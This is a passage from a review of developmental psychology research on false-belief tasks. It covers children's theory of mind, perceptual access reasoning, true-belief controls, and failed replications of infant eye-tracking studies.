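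Wellman and colleagues argue that if the task's difficulty hides what young children know, an easier version should help the youngest most and bring them above chance. Easier versions did neither. The first half of the argument is weak, because four-year-olds are also still developing memory and self-control, so an easier task could well help them just as much. The second half is stronger. If three-year-olds understand Maxi's belief and are misled only by seeing the chocolate's hiding place, they should do well once the chocolate is gone, but they guess. They still have to follow the story and interpret the question, though, so removing the chocolate removes only one obstacle. Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the pooled results were methodologically useful but brought no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind.

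Some of the best evidence for the nativists comes from Zaitchik-Samet's doctoral thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989). Children heard a story in which a character announces that he will lie about where an object is. Some of the children saw the object's real location, while others only heard about it. Three-year-olds correctly attributed a false belief to the deceived character if they had only heard about the real location, but not if they had seen it. A child without the concept of belief should do badly in both conditions. However, the liar mentions the false location, so a child with no vivid memory of the real one might pass by repeating the lie.

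#### Self-control

Children who do well on tests of self-control also tend to do well on false-belief tests. This could simply be because the Sally task requires self-control, since the child must resist answering with the marble's real location. Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, tested this explanation with 56 Austrian children aged three to six. The children sorted cards by colour, then had to drop that rule and sort them by size. Success at this correlated at 0.65 with success at predicting where a mistaken character would look.

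The same children also heard about identical twins who put a ball in a box. One twin leaves the room, and the other moves the ball to a second box. Later the first twin looks in the empty box, and the child has to say whether he looks there because he left the room or because he stayed and played with the ball. The child can see where the twin is looking, so she does not have to hold back a wrong prediction. If the need to hold one back had produced the correlation, the correlation should have been weaker here, but it was again 0.65.

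Self-control may still help children acquire the concept in the first place. A child who can hardly take her mind off how things are will seldom think about what someone else believes about them. But self-control cannot be sufficient, because Chinese preschoolers do better than North American ones on tests of it yet do not pass false-belief tests any earlier. The link may also be weaker than the Austrian result suggests. In a meta-analysis described by Im-Bolter and colleagues (2016), Devine and Hughes (2014) found that self-control and false-belief scores share 15 per cent of their variation, and 8 per cent after accounting for verbal ability.

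#### Language

Mandarin and Cantonese have verbs that mean "to think falsely", which make the test question much clearer. Liu and colleagues found that these verbs nearly doubled the odds of a right answer, but they helped children of all ages, and the youngest still did worse than chance. So unclear wording explains some of the wrong answers, but not most of the improvement with age.

Language may matter more for learning about beliefs than for taking the test. Deaf children with hearing parents often learn to sign late, and so miss years of conversation about what people think and want. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared these late signers with deaf children who had signed with their deaf parents from the start. They used pictures of thoughts to keep the language of the test simple. The late signers still did worse, even after the researchers took grammar, spatial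 ability and self-control into account. This fits the view that children learn about beliefs partly from conversation, and is hard to explain by trouble understanding the test question alone.

### A photograph in place of a mind

Zaitchik-Samet also asked whether three-year-olds' difficulty is specific to reasoning about minds. To test this, she devised the false-photograph task, in which a photograph replaces Sally's belief.

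The child first takes a picture with a Polaroid camera and watches it develop. Then the puppet Bert takes a rubber duck out of the bathtub, puts it on the bed and photographs it. Ernie puts the duck back in the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" The right answer is the bed, but a child who goes by where the duck is now will say the bathtub.

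Children found the photograph questions no easier than the belief questions. In the first experiment, three- and four-year-olds did about as well as chance, and only five-year-olds did reliably better. In the second, four-year-olds answered 94 per cent of the belief questions correctly but only 72 per cent of the photograph questions, although they had just told the experimenter where the object was when the photograph was taken. In a third, Bert lay on a mat for his photograph, and then Big Bird took his place. Three-year-olds correctly said who was on the mat in the picture only 25 per cent of the time.

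Zaitchik-Samet also tested whether the children had failed because they could not keep track of so many steps. She built a tube with a rod across it. The child dropped in a toy and the rod came out, so that the toy fell into a hidden compartment. The rod then went back in, and a second toy stayed at the top. Three-year-olds correctly said where both toys were 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They could follow a similar series of events as long as it did not produce a picture. She concluded that young children have trouble with representations in general, whether in someone's head or on paper.

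That conclusion assumes that children fail the two tasks for the same reason. Perner, Leekam and colleagues tested this in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion* with 67 three- and four-year-olds, using a doll who changed her dress after someone had looked at her or photographed her. The tasks were again about equally hard, with 56 per cent of children passing the belief version and 45 per cent the photograph version. But the correlation between them was only 0.15, so children who failed one task were not much more likely than other children to fail the second. If children failed both tasks because they lacked the same concept, mostly the same children should have failed both.

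In a later experiment, the researchers had children look at the back of the photograph while answering, and correct answers rose from about 35 to 67 per cent. Looking at the person with the mistaken belief raised correct answers only from 28 to 33 per cent. Perner and colleagues think that many children took the photograph question to be about the real doll, and that looking at the photograph cleared this up. They also point out that the photograph correctly shows what the doll was wearing earlier, so it is not really false, whereas the onlooker is wrong about what the doll is wearing now.

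### Two reasons not to equate the test with theory of mind

Bloom and German give two reasons for not treating the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind. The first is that passing it requires other abilities as well. They cite the false-photograph task and tasks that involve no representation. In one of the latter, a marble goes into a box, and the experimenter hides the box and an empty basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, a second marble then moves from a copy of the box to a copy of the basket. When asked where the hidden marble is, three-year-olds tend to say it is in the basket. They can evidently be misled by what is in front of them even when the task doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

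The low correlation between children's scores on the photograph and belief tasks weakens this argument a little, because children may fail the two tasks for different reasons. But Bloom and German do not rely on a common cause. They argue that three-year-olds struggle with several tasks that share this structure, so a wrong answer about Sally is poor evidence that a child has trouble with beliefs in particular.

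The second reason is that theory of mind involves more than understanding false belief. In one experiment Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf and later asked a parent to get it down. The children named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Children of that age also join in pretend play and work out what people are trying to do. Bloom and German add that three-year-olds and older autistic children both tend to fail the false-belief task, yet three-year-olds are far better at communicating, pretending and influencing what others do. Saying that both groups "lack a theory of mind" obscures these differences.

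The first objection is about how well the test measures an understanding of false belief, and the second is about how much we should conclude from the test even if it measures that perfectly. A three-year-old who fails may therefore know a great deal about other people's minds. Bloom and German would still keep the task because they think passing it is informative even when failing it is not. Other researchers disagree and argue that four-year-olds can pass without understanding belief at all.

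## How a child can pass without understanding belief

The psychologist William Fabricius has made this argument for more than twenty years. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, give the fullest version. They think that most four- and five-year-olds reason about other people with two rules:

- People who can see something know about it, and people who cannot see it do not.
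- People who know get things right, and people who do not know get things wrong.

Suppose Maxi comes back after his mother has moved his chocolate from cupboard A to cupboard B. A child using what Fabricius calls perceptual access reasoning notices that Maxi can't see the chocolate, concludes that he doesn't know where it is, and expects him to choose the wrong cupboard. The only wrong cupboard is A, so she says A and passes without considering where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. The Smarties task can be solved the same way. A newcomer can't see the pencil in the Smarties tube, so the child expects him to give a wrong answer, and if she has to choose between "pencil" and "Smarties", the wrong answer is "Smarties".

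### Ignorance and false belief

A child using this method treats not knowing something as being wrong about it. If Maxi doesn't know which of two cupboards holds the chocolate, he has to guess and will be right about half the time, but if he wrongly believes it is in cupboard A, he will look there every time. To tell these cases apart, a child has to consider what Maxi thinks as well as whether he knows.

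Fabricius and colleagues tested this with stories that leave out whatever would give the character a false belief, so he has no belief on the matter. Most children still predicted that he would get it wrong.

A child who reasons in this way also ignores what Maxi remembers. When he leaves and comes back, she treats his return as a new situation and considers only what he can see now, not what he saw before he left.

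### A third cupboard

With two cupboards, a child who reasons only that Maxi will get it wrong still gives the right answer. To prevent this, Fabricius and colleagues add a third. Maxi puts his chocolate in cupboard A and then watches his mother move it to B. After he goes out, she moves it to C. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back.

A child who tracks Maxi's belief will say B, because that is where he last saw the chocolate. A child who goes by where the chocolate is now will say C. A child using perceptual access reasoning knows that Maxi will not choose C, but A and B are both wrong locations, so she has to pick between them at random.

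| Story | Child who tracks belief | Child who uses perceptual access reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maxi leaves the chocolate in A. It moves to B while he is out. | A | A |
| Maxi sees it move from A to B. It moves to C while he is out. | B | A or B, equally often |
| Maxi sees it move from A to B and stays in the room. | B | B |
| Maxi sees it move from A to B, goes out and comes back. | B | A |
| The chocolate is in B, and Maxi has never seen it in either cupboard. | A or B, since he must guess | A |

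One story with three cupboards is not enough to tell the two children apart, because the second child will say B half the time. The chance that she will say B in three such stories in a row is only one in eight.

In 2003, Fabricius and Khalil gave 132 five-year-olds tasks with three possible answers. In one of them, a sponge looked like a rock, and a character called Yogi pretended it was his car. The experimenter asked separately whether someone who only looked at it would think it was a sponge, a rock or Yogi's car. Across the tasks, 61 per cent of the children avoided the true answer, about as many as passed ordinary false-belief tests. But only about half of these children said yes only to the mistaken belief. The others said yes to the irrelevant answer, to both false answers or to neither.

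Perner and Horn suspected that three yes-or-no questions had confused the children. They asked a single open question instead, and 90 per cent of the four-and-a-half-year-olds who avoided the true answer gave the one that matched the character's belief. Fabricius and colleagues repeated Perner and Horn's tasks in seven studies with 166 children, varying small details of the stories. When they pooled their results with the original ones, that share was 64 per cent for hiding places, 52 per cent for a familiar box with something unexpected in it, and 88 per cent for a plain box. For hiding places, it ranged from 7 to 100 per cent across studies.

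Much of that range depends on where the object started. If it started in the place where the character later believed it to be, 90 per cent of the children who avoided the real location chose that place. If it started in the irrelevant place, only 39 per cent did. The experimenters had asked where the character would look *first*, and Fabricius and colleagues suggest that this word led children to name the first hiding place. If so, many of these children may have used that simpler shortcut rather than tracking belief or choosing at random between the other two places.

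In a further experiment, 40 children with an average age of five heard three stories, each with three possible answers. After each story, the experimenter asked whether the character would know the truth, and then which of the two wrong answers the character would believe. For all three stories, 32 children correctly said that the character would not know. Only 13 chose the answer the character would believe all three times, although 31 passed an ordinary test with two cupboards. The children's temptation to name the real location can't explain most of this gap, because the experimenter offered only the two wrong answers and few children insisted on the real one.

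Fabricius and colleagues sorted the children by their pattern of answers. Twelve looked like consistent belief trackers and nine like consistent users of perceptual access reasoning, while the other nineteen were inconsistent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many five-year-olds do not reliably track belief than it is for any particular account of what they do instead.

The third option may also be too much to remember. Pesch and colleagues tested this in 85 four- and five-year-olds by measuring their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They found that children with better working memory did better on the three-answer task about a container's contents. But according to the editorial *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities*, working memory was not related to performance on the hiding-place version, so it is at best part of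 the explanation.

### Failing the easier test

If young children use perceptual access reasoning, they should fail some stories in which nobody is mistaken. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to B, goes out and comes back. He knows where it is, but he can't see into the cupboard, so the child will expect him to get it wrong and say he will look in A. Children should therefore begin to fail true-belief controls at about the age when they begin to pass false-belief tests.

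Fabricius and colleagues describe an experiment in which children found a pencil in an M&Ms bag and then watched the experimenter replace it with real M&Ms. When asked what someone who had not looked in the bag would think was in it, five-year-olds tended to say a pencil.

The pattern also appears in published results on hiding places, which Fabricius and colleagues pooled from 76 groups with 1,324 children. On average, three-year-olds answered correctly in 87 per cent of cases, four-year-olds in 76 per cent and five-year-olds in 53 per cent. Among children of six and over, the figure rose to 71 per cent. Fabricius and colleagues conclude that children start to understand belief, true or false, only at about six or seven. That is two or three years later than the usual reading of the false-belief test suggests.

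Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, tested 171 people from age three to adulthood and found a deeper dip in accuracy. In the ordinary hiding-place story, four-year-olds answered the true-belief question correctly 21 per cent of the time and six-year-olds 15 per cent, according to Fabricius and colleagues. Ten-year-olds were right 83 per cent of the time. Each age group had only about ten children.

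These children should not have failed if they were using perceptual access reasoning, because the character left and came back before the object moved, watched the move and stayed until the question. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy therefore took the result as evidence against Fabricius. But Fabricius learned from Rakoczy that the children had been asked, in German, where the character would look *first*, a word the English paper left out. Fabricius and colleagues think that "first" suggests to children that the first search will fail. In an earlier experiment by Rai and Mitchell, five-year-olds' success rate on a true-belief story was 85 per cent with one wording of the question and 25 per cent when they were asked where the character would look first.

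This defence explains the result, but it also partly supports the other side. If one word can make children expect a mistake, they are trying to work out why the adult is asking.

### A question that is too obvious

Rakoczy and his colleagues think children fail true-belief controls mainly because the question makes them suspect they have missed something. The child, the experimenter and the character have all just watched a toy go into a box, and the experimenter then asks where the character thinks the toy is. People seldom ask what someone believes unless that person might be wrong, so the child rejects the obvious answer.

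On this view, three-year-olds pass because they take the question literally. Children from the age of four understand enough about other people's minds to wonder why anyone would ask it. By eight to ten, they have learned to make sense of even very odd questions. This is called a pragmatic explanation, because pragmatics is the study of how people use the situation as well as the words to work out what a speaker means.

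If the explanation is right, the question should become easier when there is a reason to ask it. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy told 101 children stories with two animals, only one of which saw the object move, and asked what each animal thought. This gives children more to remember, but four-year-olds got both questions right 68 per cent of the time and six-year-olds 82 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Children who did well on one question now tended to do well on the other, whereas with a single character they had tended to do badly on the other. However, the experimenters had also stopped asking where the character would look first, so the second animal may not fully explain these results.

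Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür then tried other ways of making the question less strange. Their 2020 paper, *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart...*, reports seven experiments with mixed results.

One false-belief task had no test question. A helper saw which of two identical boxes held a sticker, and the experimenter then swapped the boxes, either in front of the helper or behind her back. The helper pointed to a box, and the child searched for the sticker. When the helper had seen the swap, children of every age from four to seven did well, but they could do so by always trusting her, without thinking about what she believed. When she had not seen it, only the seven-year-olds did better than chance. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür put this down to the difficulty of the task, though seven is also about the age at which Fabricius expects children to understand belief.

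In another experiment, 31 children aged four to six did well on equally obvious questions about what a photograph showed but badly on the true-belief questions, so obvious questions confuse children only when they are about someone's point of view. This fits the pragmatic explanation, but it also fits perceptual access reasoning, since a child has no reason to apply rules about knowing to a photograph.

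The researchers also warned children that some of the questions were meant for babies. This helped, but only if the true-belief stories came first. In three experiments, children still did poorly when the question came from someone who had missed the events, which was meant to make it seem like a real request for information. They also did poorly when the character had been mistaken earlier in the story, although this should have made the question seem worth asking. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür suggest that these changes may not have been convincing enough. That is possible, but it makes the pragmatic explanation harder to test, because any failure can be blamed on the wording.

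### The two explanations in one experiment

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. All the children heard about a cat that watches a flower move from one box to another. In some versions, the cat then leaves and comes back, nobody reminds the child what the cat saw, and the experimenter asks where the cat will look first. Fabricius thinks these three features cause children to fail, and the other versions omit them. Half of the children also heard about a cow that missed the move, which gives the experimenter a reason to ask about the cat.

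Among the 117 children who had passed an ordinary false-belief test, only 20 per cent of answers about the cat were right when the story had all of Fabricius's features and no cow. Either removing those features or adding the cow raised children's accuracy above chance.

The most informative version included the cow and all of Fabricius's features. A child using perceptual access reasoning should say that both animals will get it wrong, because neither can see the flower when it returns. But children tended to answer correctly about both. Fabricius replied in 2026 that older children had produced this result and that four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 55 per cent, no better than chance.

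Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that he included children who had failed the ordinary false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75 per cent right. This is the right group to examine, because the dispute is about children who pass. But each version of the story had only about ten children of each age, and fewer four-year-olds once those who failed are left out. Rakoczy and Schidelko also acknowledge that this analysis was exploratory, meaning that they had not committed to it before collecting the data.

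A child can use a simple method to give the right answers about both animals, although they argue that no such method exists. The child can reason that the cat saw the move and will get it right, and that the cow did not see it and will get it wrong. This is perceptual access reasoning applied to what each animal saw earlier instead of what it can see now. The result therefore counts against Fabricius's claim that children start afresh whenever a character returns. It does not show that children understand what the cow believes, because with two boxes the cow has only one way to be wrong. A story with two characters and three boxes would be a better test.

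The pragmatic explanation does not cover the three-cupboard stories, because in those the character really is mistaken and the question is a sensible one. It does show that failing a true-belief control is poor evidence that a child lacks the concept of belief, since small changes to the task can lead children to pass. The three-cupboard results show that passing with two cupboards is also poor evidence that a child has the concept. Rakoczy and Schidelko themselves suggest a compromise, in which children acquire the concept at about four but sometimes fall back on perceptual access reasoning.

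### Knowing an object by its look but not its use

A person can know an object in one way and not in another. Suppose a character knows that a box contains a dice but not that the dice is also an eraser. A second box contains an ordinary eraser. If she wants an eraser, she will go to the second box, although both boxes contain one.

Here the child has to consider what the character knows the dice *as*, not just whether she knows about it. Philosophers call this the aspect under which she knows it. When Apperly and Robinson gave children a task like this in 1998, many chose the dice or said that the character might look in either box. In a 1987 study by Russell, a man is looking for a burglar and does not know that the burglar has red hair. Asked whether one can say that he is looking for a man with red hair, most five- and six-year-olds and half of the seven-year-olds said yes. Oktay-Gür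 and Rakoczy report that in many studies children kept making such mistakes until they were between six and eight.

Rakoczy and colleagues simplified the task in 2015, and four-year-olds passed. A character sees a pen go into box 1 but does not know that it is also a rattle. She then watches the experimenter move it to box 2, hidden in the experimenter's hands and rattling. If she wants the pen, she will look in box 1. A child who names the last place where the character saw that object go will wrongly say box 2, although the same shortcut gives the right answer in the ordinary Sally story.

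Fabricius and colleagues object that perceptual access reasoning still works with two boxes. The child can reason that the character did not see a pen go into box 2, so she does not know it is there and will get it wrong. The true-belief version, in which she knows that the pen is a rattle, removes this way of passing. Perner, Huemer and Leahy gave such a version to 51 children, aged about five and a half on average. 45 per cent passed, compared with 86 per cent on an ordinary true-belief story.

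Perner and his colleagues think that a child of this age can understand that the pen is the rattle, and can keep track of what someone else believes, but cannot yet do both at once. She therefore fails to see that a character who knows the pen is a rattle will work out where the pen has gone. They do not conclude that children who fail in this way lack the concept of belief.

But four-year-olds got both questions right 64 per cent of the time in Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's stories with two characters, one who knew about the rattle and one who did not. That was nearly as often as in the ordinary hiding-place version. Children master the older aspect tasks well after the standard false-belief test, perhaps partly because those tasks are hard to follow.

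## Measuring belief tracking by gaze in infants

Almost every test described so far relies on a question, and psychologists disagree about how children understand it. Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers record where they look and for how long to find out whether they track beliefs.

The idea of measuring gaze came from work with children who could already talk. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1994 experiment in which Clements and Perner told children about a mouse called Sam. Sam thought his cheese was in box A, but the children knew it was now in box B. Each box stood in front of an exit from Sam's home. When the experimenter said that Sam would soon come out to look for his cheese, most young three-year-olds looked at the exit by box A, but when asked where he would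 come out, they said the exit by box B. Children under three did not look at the exit by box A, but they might have if the task had involved no words.

### Longer looking at an unexpected reach

Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used this tendency to test 56 infants. Each infant first watched a woman play with a toy slice of watermelon and hide it in a green box beside a yellow one. She then twice opened the doors behind the boxes and reached into the green box, as if to get the toy. The infant then saw one of four events.

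| Event | Where the toy is | Where the woman should think it is |
|---|---|---|
| She watches the yellow box slide towards the green one and back | Green | Green |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow |
| The toy moves to the yellow box while she cannot see | Yellow | Green |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box, and it moves back while she cannot see | Green | Yellow |

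Finally, the woman reached into one of the boxes and kept still while the researchers timed how long the infant kept looking. After each of the four events, infants looked longer if she reached into the box where she should not have expected the toy. For example, when the toy had moved to the yellow box without her knowledge, infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box than if she reached into the green one, even though the toy was in the yellow box.

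Together, the four events rule out several simpler explanations. Infants who expected the woman to go wherever the toy was would have shown the opposite pattern after the last two events, and infants who expected her to keep reaching into the green box would have shown it after the second and fourth. The first event rules out an expectation that she would reach for whatever she had last watched, because that was the yellow box.

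But only seven infants saw each combination of event and reach, and each infant completed only one test trial. Because there were only two boxes, the perceptual access reasoning that Fabricius attributes to five-year-olds could also explain the results, if infants apply it to what the woman saw earlier.

Onishi and Baillargeon considered a different shortcut, in which infants simply expect people to search where they last saw a thing disappear. They preferred to credit infants with understanding belief because they assumed that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, and because they had found in other experiments that infants could predict a search even when the actor had to infer where the toy was. In giving the first reason, they assumed much of what is in dispute. The second reason is better, because a rule about what people last saw does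 not predict where an actor will look for a toy she never saw hidden.

### Looking ahead of the reach

*Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) used an eye tracker to measure where 25-month-olds looked before a person acted. The children watched a film of a woman behind a panel with two windows and a lidded box in front of each window.

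The film began with two practice trials. A puppet bear put a ball in the left-hand box while the woman watched. Both windows lit up, a chime sounded, and shortly afterwards she reached through the left-hand window to get the ball. The bear then put the ball in the right-hand box, and she reached through the right-hand window. These trials were meant to teach the toddlers that she wanted the ball and that the light and chime signalled that she was about to reach. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 toddlers. They excluded 11 who did not look at the correct window before the second reach and five for other reasons, which left 20.

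The toddlers then saw one of two versions of the test:

- **Moved while she watches.** The bear puts the ball in the left-hand box, moves it to the right-hand box and goes back to close the left-hand lid. A phone rings and the woman turns away. The bear takes the ball out of the right-hand box and leaves with it.
- **Moved while she is away.** The bear puts the ball in the left-hand box. The phone rings and the woman turns away. The bear moves the ball to the right-hand box, then takes it out and leaves with it.

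When she turns back, she should think the ball is on the right in the first version and on the left in the second. The windows light up, and the eye tracker records which one the toddler looks at first.

| What the toddler goes by | Moved while she watches | Moved while she is away |
|---|---|---|
| The ball's first place | Left (wrong) | Left (correct) |
| The ball's last place before it left | Right (correct) | Right (wrong) |
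| The last box the bear touched | Right (correct) | Right (wrong) |
| The last box the woman attended to | Left (wrong) | Left (correct) |
| Where the woman last saw the ball | Right (correct) | Left (correct) |
| Where the woman thinks the ball is | Right (correct) | Left (correct) |

Nine of the ten toddlers who saw the first version looked at the correct window, as did eight of the ten who saw the second. A group of 20 toddlers would do this well by guessing about once in 800 attempts. The toddlers also looked at the correct window for almost twice as long as the other one.

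Removing the ball meant that a toddler could not look at the correct window just because the ball was there. It also left both boxes empty, so a toddler who simply expected the woman to be wrong had no reason to prefer either window. The third cupboard in Fabricius's stories served this second purpose too.

Southgate and colleagues acknowledged that a child could still succeed in both versions by relying on where the woman last saw the ball. According to *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, Senju and colleagues later used real and trick blindfolds to test whether 18-month-olds use their own experience to judge what an actor can see.

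### What happened when others repeated it

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues made a close copy of the film, using the version in which the ball moves while the woman is away. They tested 78 toddlers but could use data from only 17, mainly because 51 failed the check on the second practice trial. Six of the 17 looked first at the correct window. When the researchers also counted toddlers who had failed the check, 28 of 58 looked at the correct window, about as many as guessing would produce.

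In the replication, the light and chime lasted two seconds instead of the original one, so the toddlers had to wait longer for the reach. Adults who watched the same film did better, with 36 of the 54 whose data were usable looking first at the correct window. But a quarter of the 115 adults tested failed the practice check, although they almost certainly understood that a woman would reach for a ball.

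Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, used the original film, changing only the sound of the phone to a bell. The team, which included Southgate and Csibra, fixed its methods in advance and tested 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. They excluded 70 for inattention, procedural errors or looking at neither side. Only 49 of the remaining 90 (54 per cent) looked to the correct side on the second practice trial, and 22 of those 49 did so in the belief test.

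| Study | Toddlers tested | Toddlers included | Looked first to the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues | 36 | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, second experiment | 78 | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| Kampis and colleagues | 160 | 49 | 22 (45%) |

In total, 45 of 86 toddlers (52 per cent) looked to the correct side. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the original result is unreliable and that researchers should stop using it as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs.

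Other gaze experiments have also been hard to replicate. *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults*, by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, describes Kulke and Rakoczy's review of 65 attempts to replicate nonverbal tests of theory of mind, 36 of which measured anticipatory looking. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes with every method. In some of the partial successes, participants looked to the correct place when the character's belief was true but were at chance when it was false. A participant could produce that pattern by distinguishing people who know from people who don't, without considering what those who don't know believe.

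### Why ordinary actions come first

On the second practice trial, the woman sees where the ball goes and nobody moves it afterwards. A toddler who expects her to reach for the ball only has to look at the window beside it. If toddlers don't do this, the film isn't prompting them to look where they expect her to reach, and their looks in the belief test can't show whether they understand belief. Kampis and colleagues therefore say their result is not evidence that two-year-olds lack this ability.

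Excluding toddlers who fail the check does not solve the problem, because a toddler who looks at random has an even chance of passing it. Suppose that 8 toddlers in 100 anticipate the reach and the other 92 look at random. All 8 will pass, along with about 46 of the others, for a total of 54, the same percentage as in Copenhagen and Budapest. Even if all 8 also track beliefs, we should expect only about 31 of the 54 to look to the correct side in the belief test. In a group of 49, that would be 28 correct looks, compared with 24 or 25 from guessing, a difference that an experiment of that size could easily miss.

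The original study has the same weakness. Kampis and colleagues counted 20 of 31 toddlers as passing its practice check, and a group looking at random would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time. The toddlers who passed may have been exploring the screen or reacting to the lights. This possibility makes their high score in the belief test harder to interpret, but does not explain the score.

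People can also have a correct expectation without showing it in where they look. Kampis and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Leslie in which adults did not look ahead correctly when the object stayed in the other box instead of leaving the scene. Adults can surely work out where someone with a mistaken belief will reach, so where they looked must have depended on something else.

### Knowing and not knowing, in 47 laboratories

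ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between researchers who ran the original studies and others who failed to replicate them, started by testing whether viewers anticipate ordinary actions. In its new animated film, one character chases another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of the two lower exits. The character being chased hides in one of the boxes. While the chaser is in the tunnel, where viewers look can show which exit they expect it to use.

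In a pilot study, toddlers looked first at the correct exit 68 per cent of the time and adults 69 per cent, according to the manuscript reprinted in Zimmer (2025), *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. The film therefore prompted many viewers to look ahead when belief did not matter.

The team then tested whether viewers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which is simpler than tracking a false belief. In one version, the chaser watches the other character hide in one box and then move to the other. In the second, the chaser sees the character enter the tunnel but misses everything after that, so it does not know which box to try. A viewer who takes this into account should look at the exit by the occupied box more often when the chaser knows where the character is than when it does not.

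In a preprint, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) reported that the 703 adults showed the predicted difference but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Zimmer explains that the toddlers tended to look towards the occupied box in both versions, and did so more when the chaser did not know where the other character was.

Nobody predicted this result, and it doesn't fit the rule that ignorant people get things wrong either, because toddlers following that rule should have looked towards the empty box. The two versions also differed in how long the chaser was away, because the team did not want to interrupt the action with a long pause. The toddlers may have responded to that difference rather than to what the chaser knew. The adults' results show that the film can reveal whether adults distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but not whether it can do the same for two-year-olds.

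### When infants misremember what they saw

Infants could also make the correct prediction because they are wrong about where the object is. In 2020, Southgate proposed that young infants remember events better when someone else is watching too. If a toy moves while the other person is away, the infant may still remember it in the old place. An infant in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment could therefore expect the woman to reach for the old place simply because the infant thinks the toy is there.

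Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, tested this with 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds. They measured the infants' pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. The infants watched films in which an object rolled into one hiding place and then another. A woman in the film either watched the second move or missed it because a curtain blocked her view. The object then came out of either the second hiding place or, impossibly, the first.

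When the woman had missed the move, the nine-month-olds' pupils widened more if the object came out of its real location than if it came out of the old one. They seemed to have expected it where she had last seen it. The eighteen-month-olds showed the opposite pattern, as would be expected if they remembered the move, but only for about three-quarters of a second of the five seconds analysed.

Some other results fit the theory less well. The nine-month-olds showed little sign of remembering where the object was if the woman *had* watched it move, although the theory predicts that they should remember such events best. The memory error also did not help infants predict what she would do. In separate trials, she reached into one of the hiding places, and neither age group's pupil responses showed that they had correctly expected where she would reach when she had a false belief. Before she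 reached, the eighteen-month-olds tended to look towards the object's real place whether or not she had seen it move there.

### Early understanding, two systems or simple novelty

Onishi and Baillargeon think that infants already understand belief and that the usual tests are too demanding for three-year-olds. Southgate and colleagues suggested that young children struggle because they take a "where" question to be about the object rather than the person looking for it. This would explain how toddlers could pass a wordless test when much older children fail the spoken version. However, toddlers in the two recent experiments looked towards the hidden object or character even though nobody had asked them anything. They may have been looking at what interested them rather than predicting an action, in which case leaving out the question does not stop the real location from attracting their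 gaze.

Apperly and Butterfill argued in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking what others think. One is present early in life and works fast, but it can follow only simple facts, such as where someone last encountered an object. The other develops later, takes effort and handles beliefs in general. Adults have both. On their account, a child could look at the correct exit for Sam the mouse and still name the wrong one because the looking and the answer come from different systems.

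This theory predicts that the fast system can track a mistake about where something is but not about what it is, as when someone does not know that a pen is also a rattle. Low and Watts reported this pattern in the anticipatory looks of both children and adults in 2013. But the theory was designed to explain why infants pass tests that three-year-olds fail, so it loses much of its support if infants do not reliably pass.

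Cecilia Heyes reviewed more than twenty infant experiments in 2014 and argued that none of them required an understanding of belief. On her account, infants' looking depends on how much the colours, shapes and movements in front of them differ from what they saw earlier and what they remember or expect. A distraction can change what they remember, and so what seems new to them later.

In *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, Falck, Brinck and Lindgren (2014) offer a related explanation based on attention. In an experiment by Kovács and colleagues, seven-month-olds watched a ball roll behind a barrier and later leave the scene. When the barrier came down to show an empty space, they looked longer if a cartoon character had missed the ball's departure. Falck and colleagues suggest that infants take more interest in events that others are watching, so they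 would remember the ball's departure less well if nobody else had watched it, and find the empty space more surprising. This also explains why the effect appeared even when the character was absent at the end, and so could not act on any belief.

Falck and colleagues accept that this cannot explain Onishi and Baillargeon's results by itself. The novelty of the woman's movement cannot explain them either. All the infants had watched her reach into the green box, yet those who saw her come to believe that the toy was in the yellow box looked longer when she reached into the green one again. Heyes can appeal to what the infants remembered, but that makes the explanation harder to test, because researchers cannot observe memories directly. Heyes proposed running the same experiments with an inanimate object in place of the person. If infants' looking followed the same pattern, researchers would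 no longer need to assume that infants attribute a belief to the person to explain it.

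## Great apes and other animals

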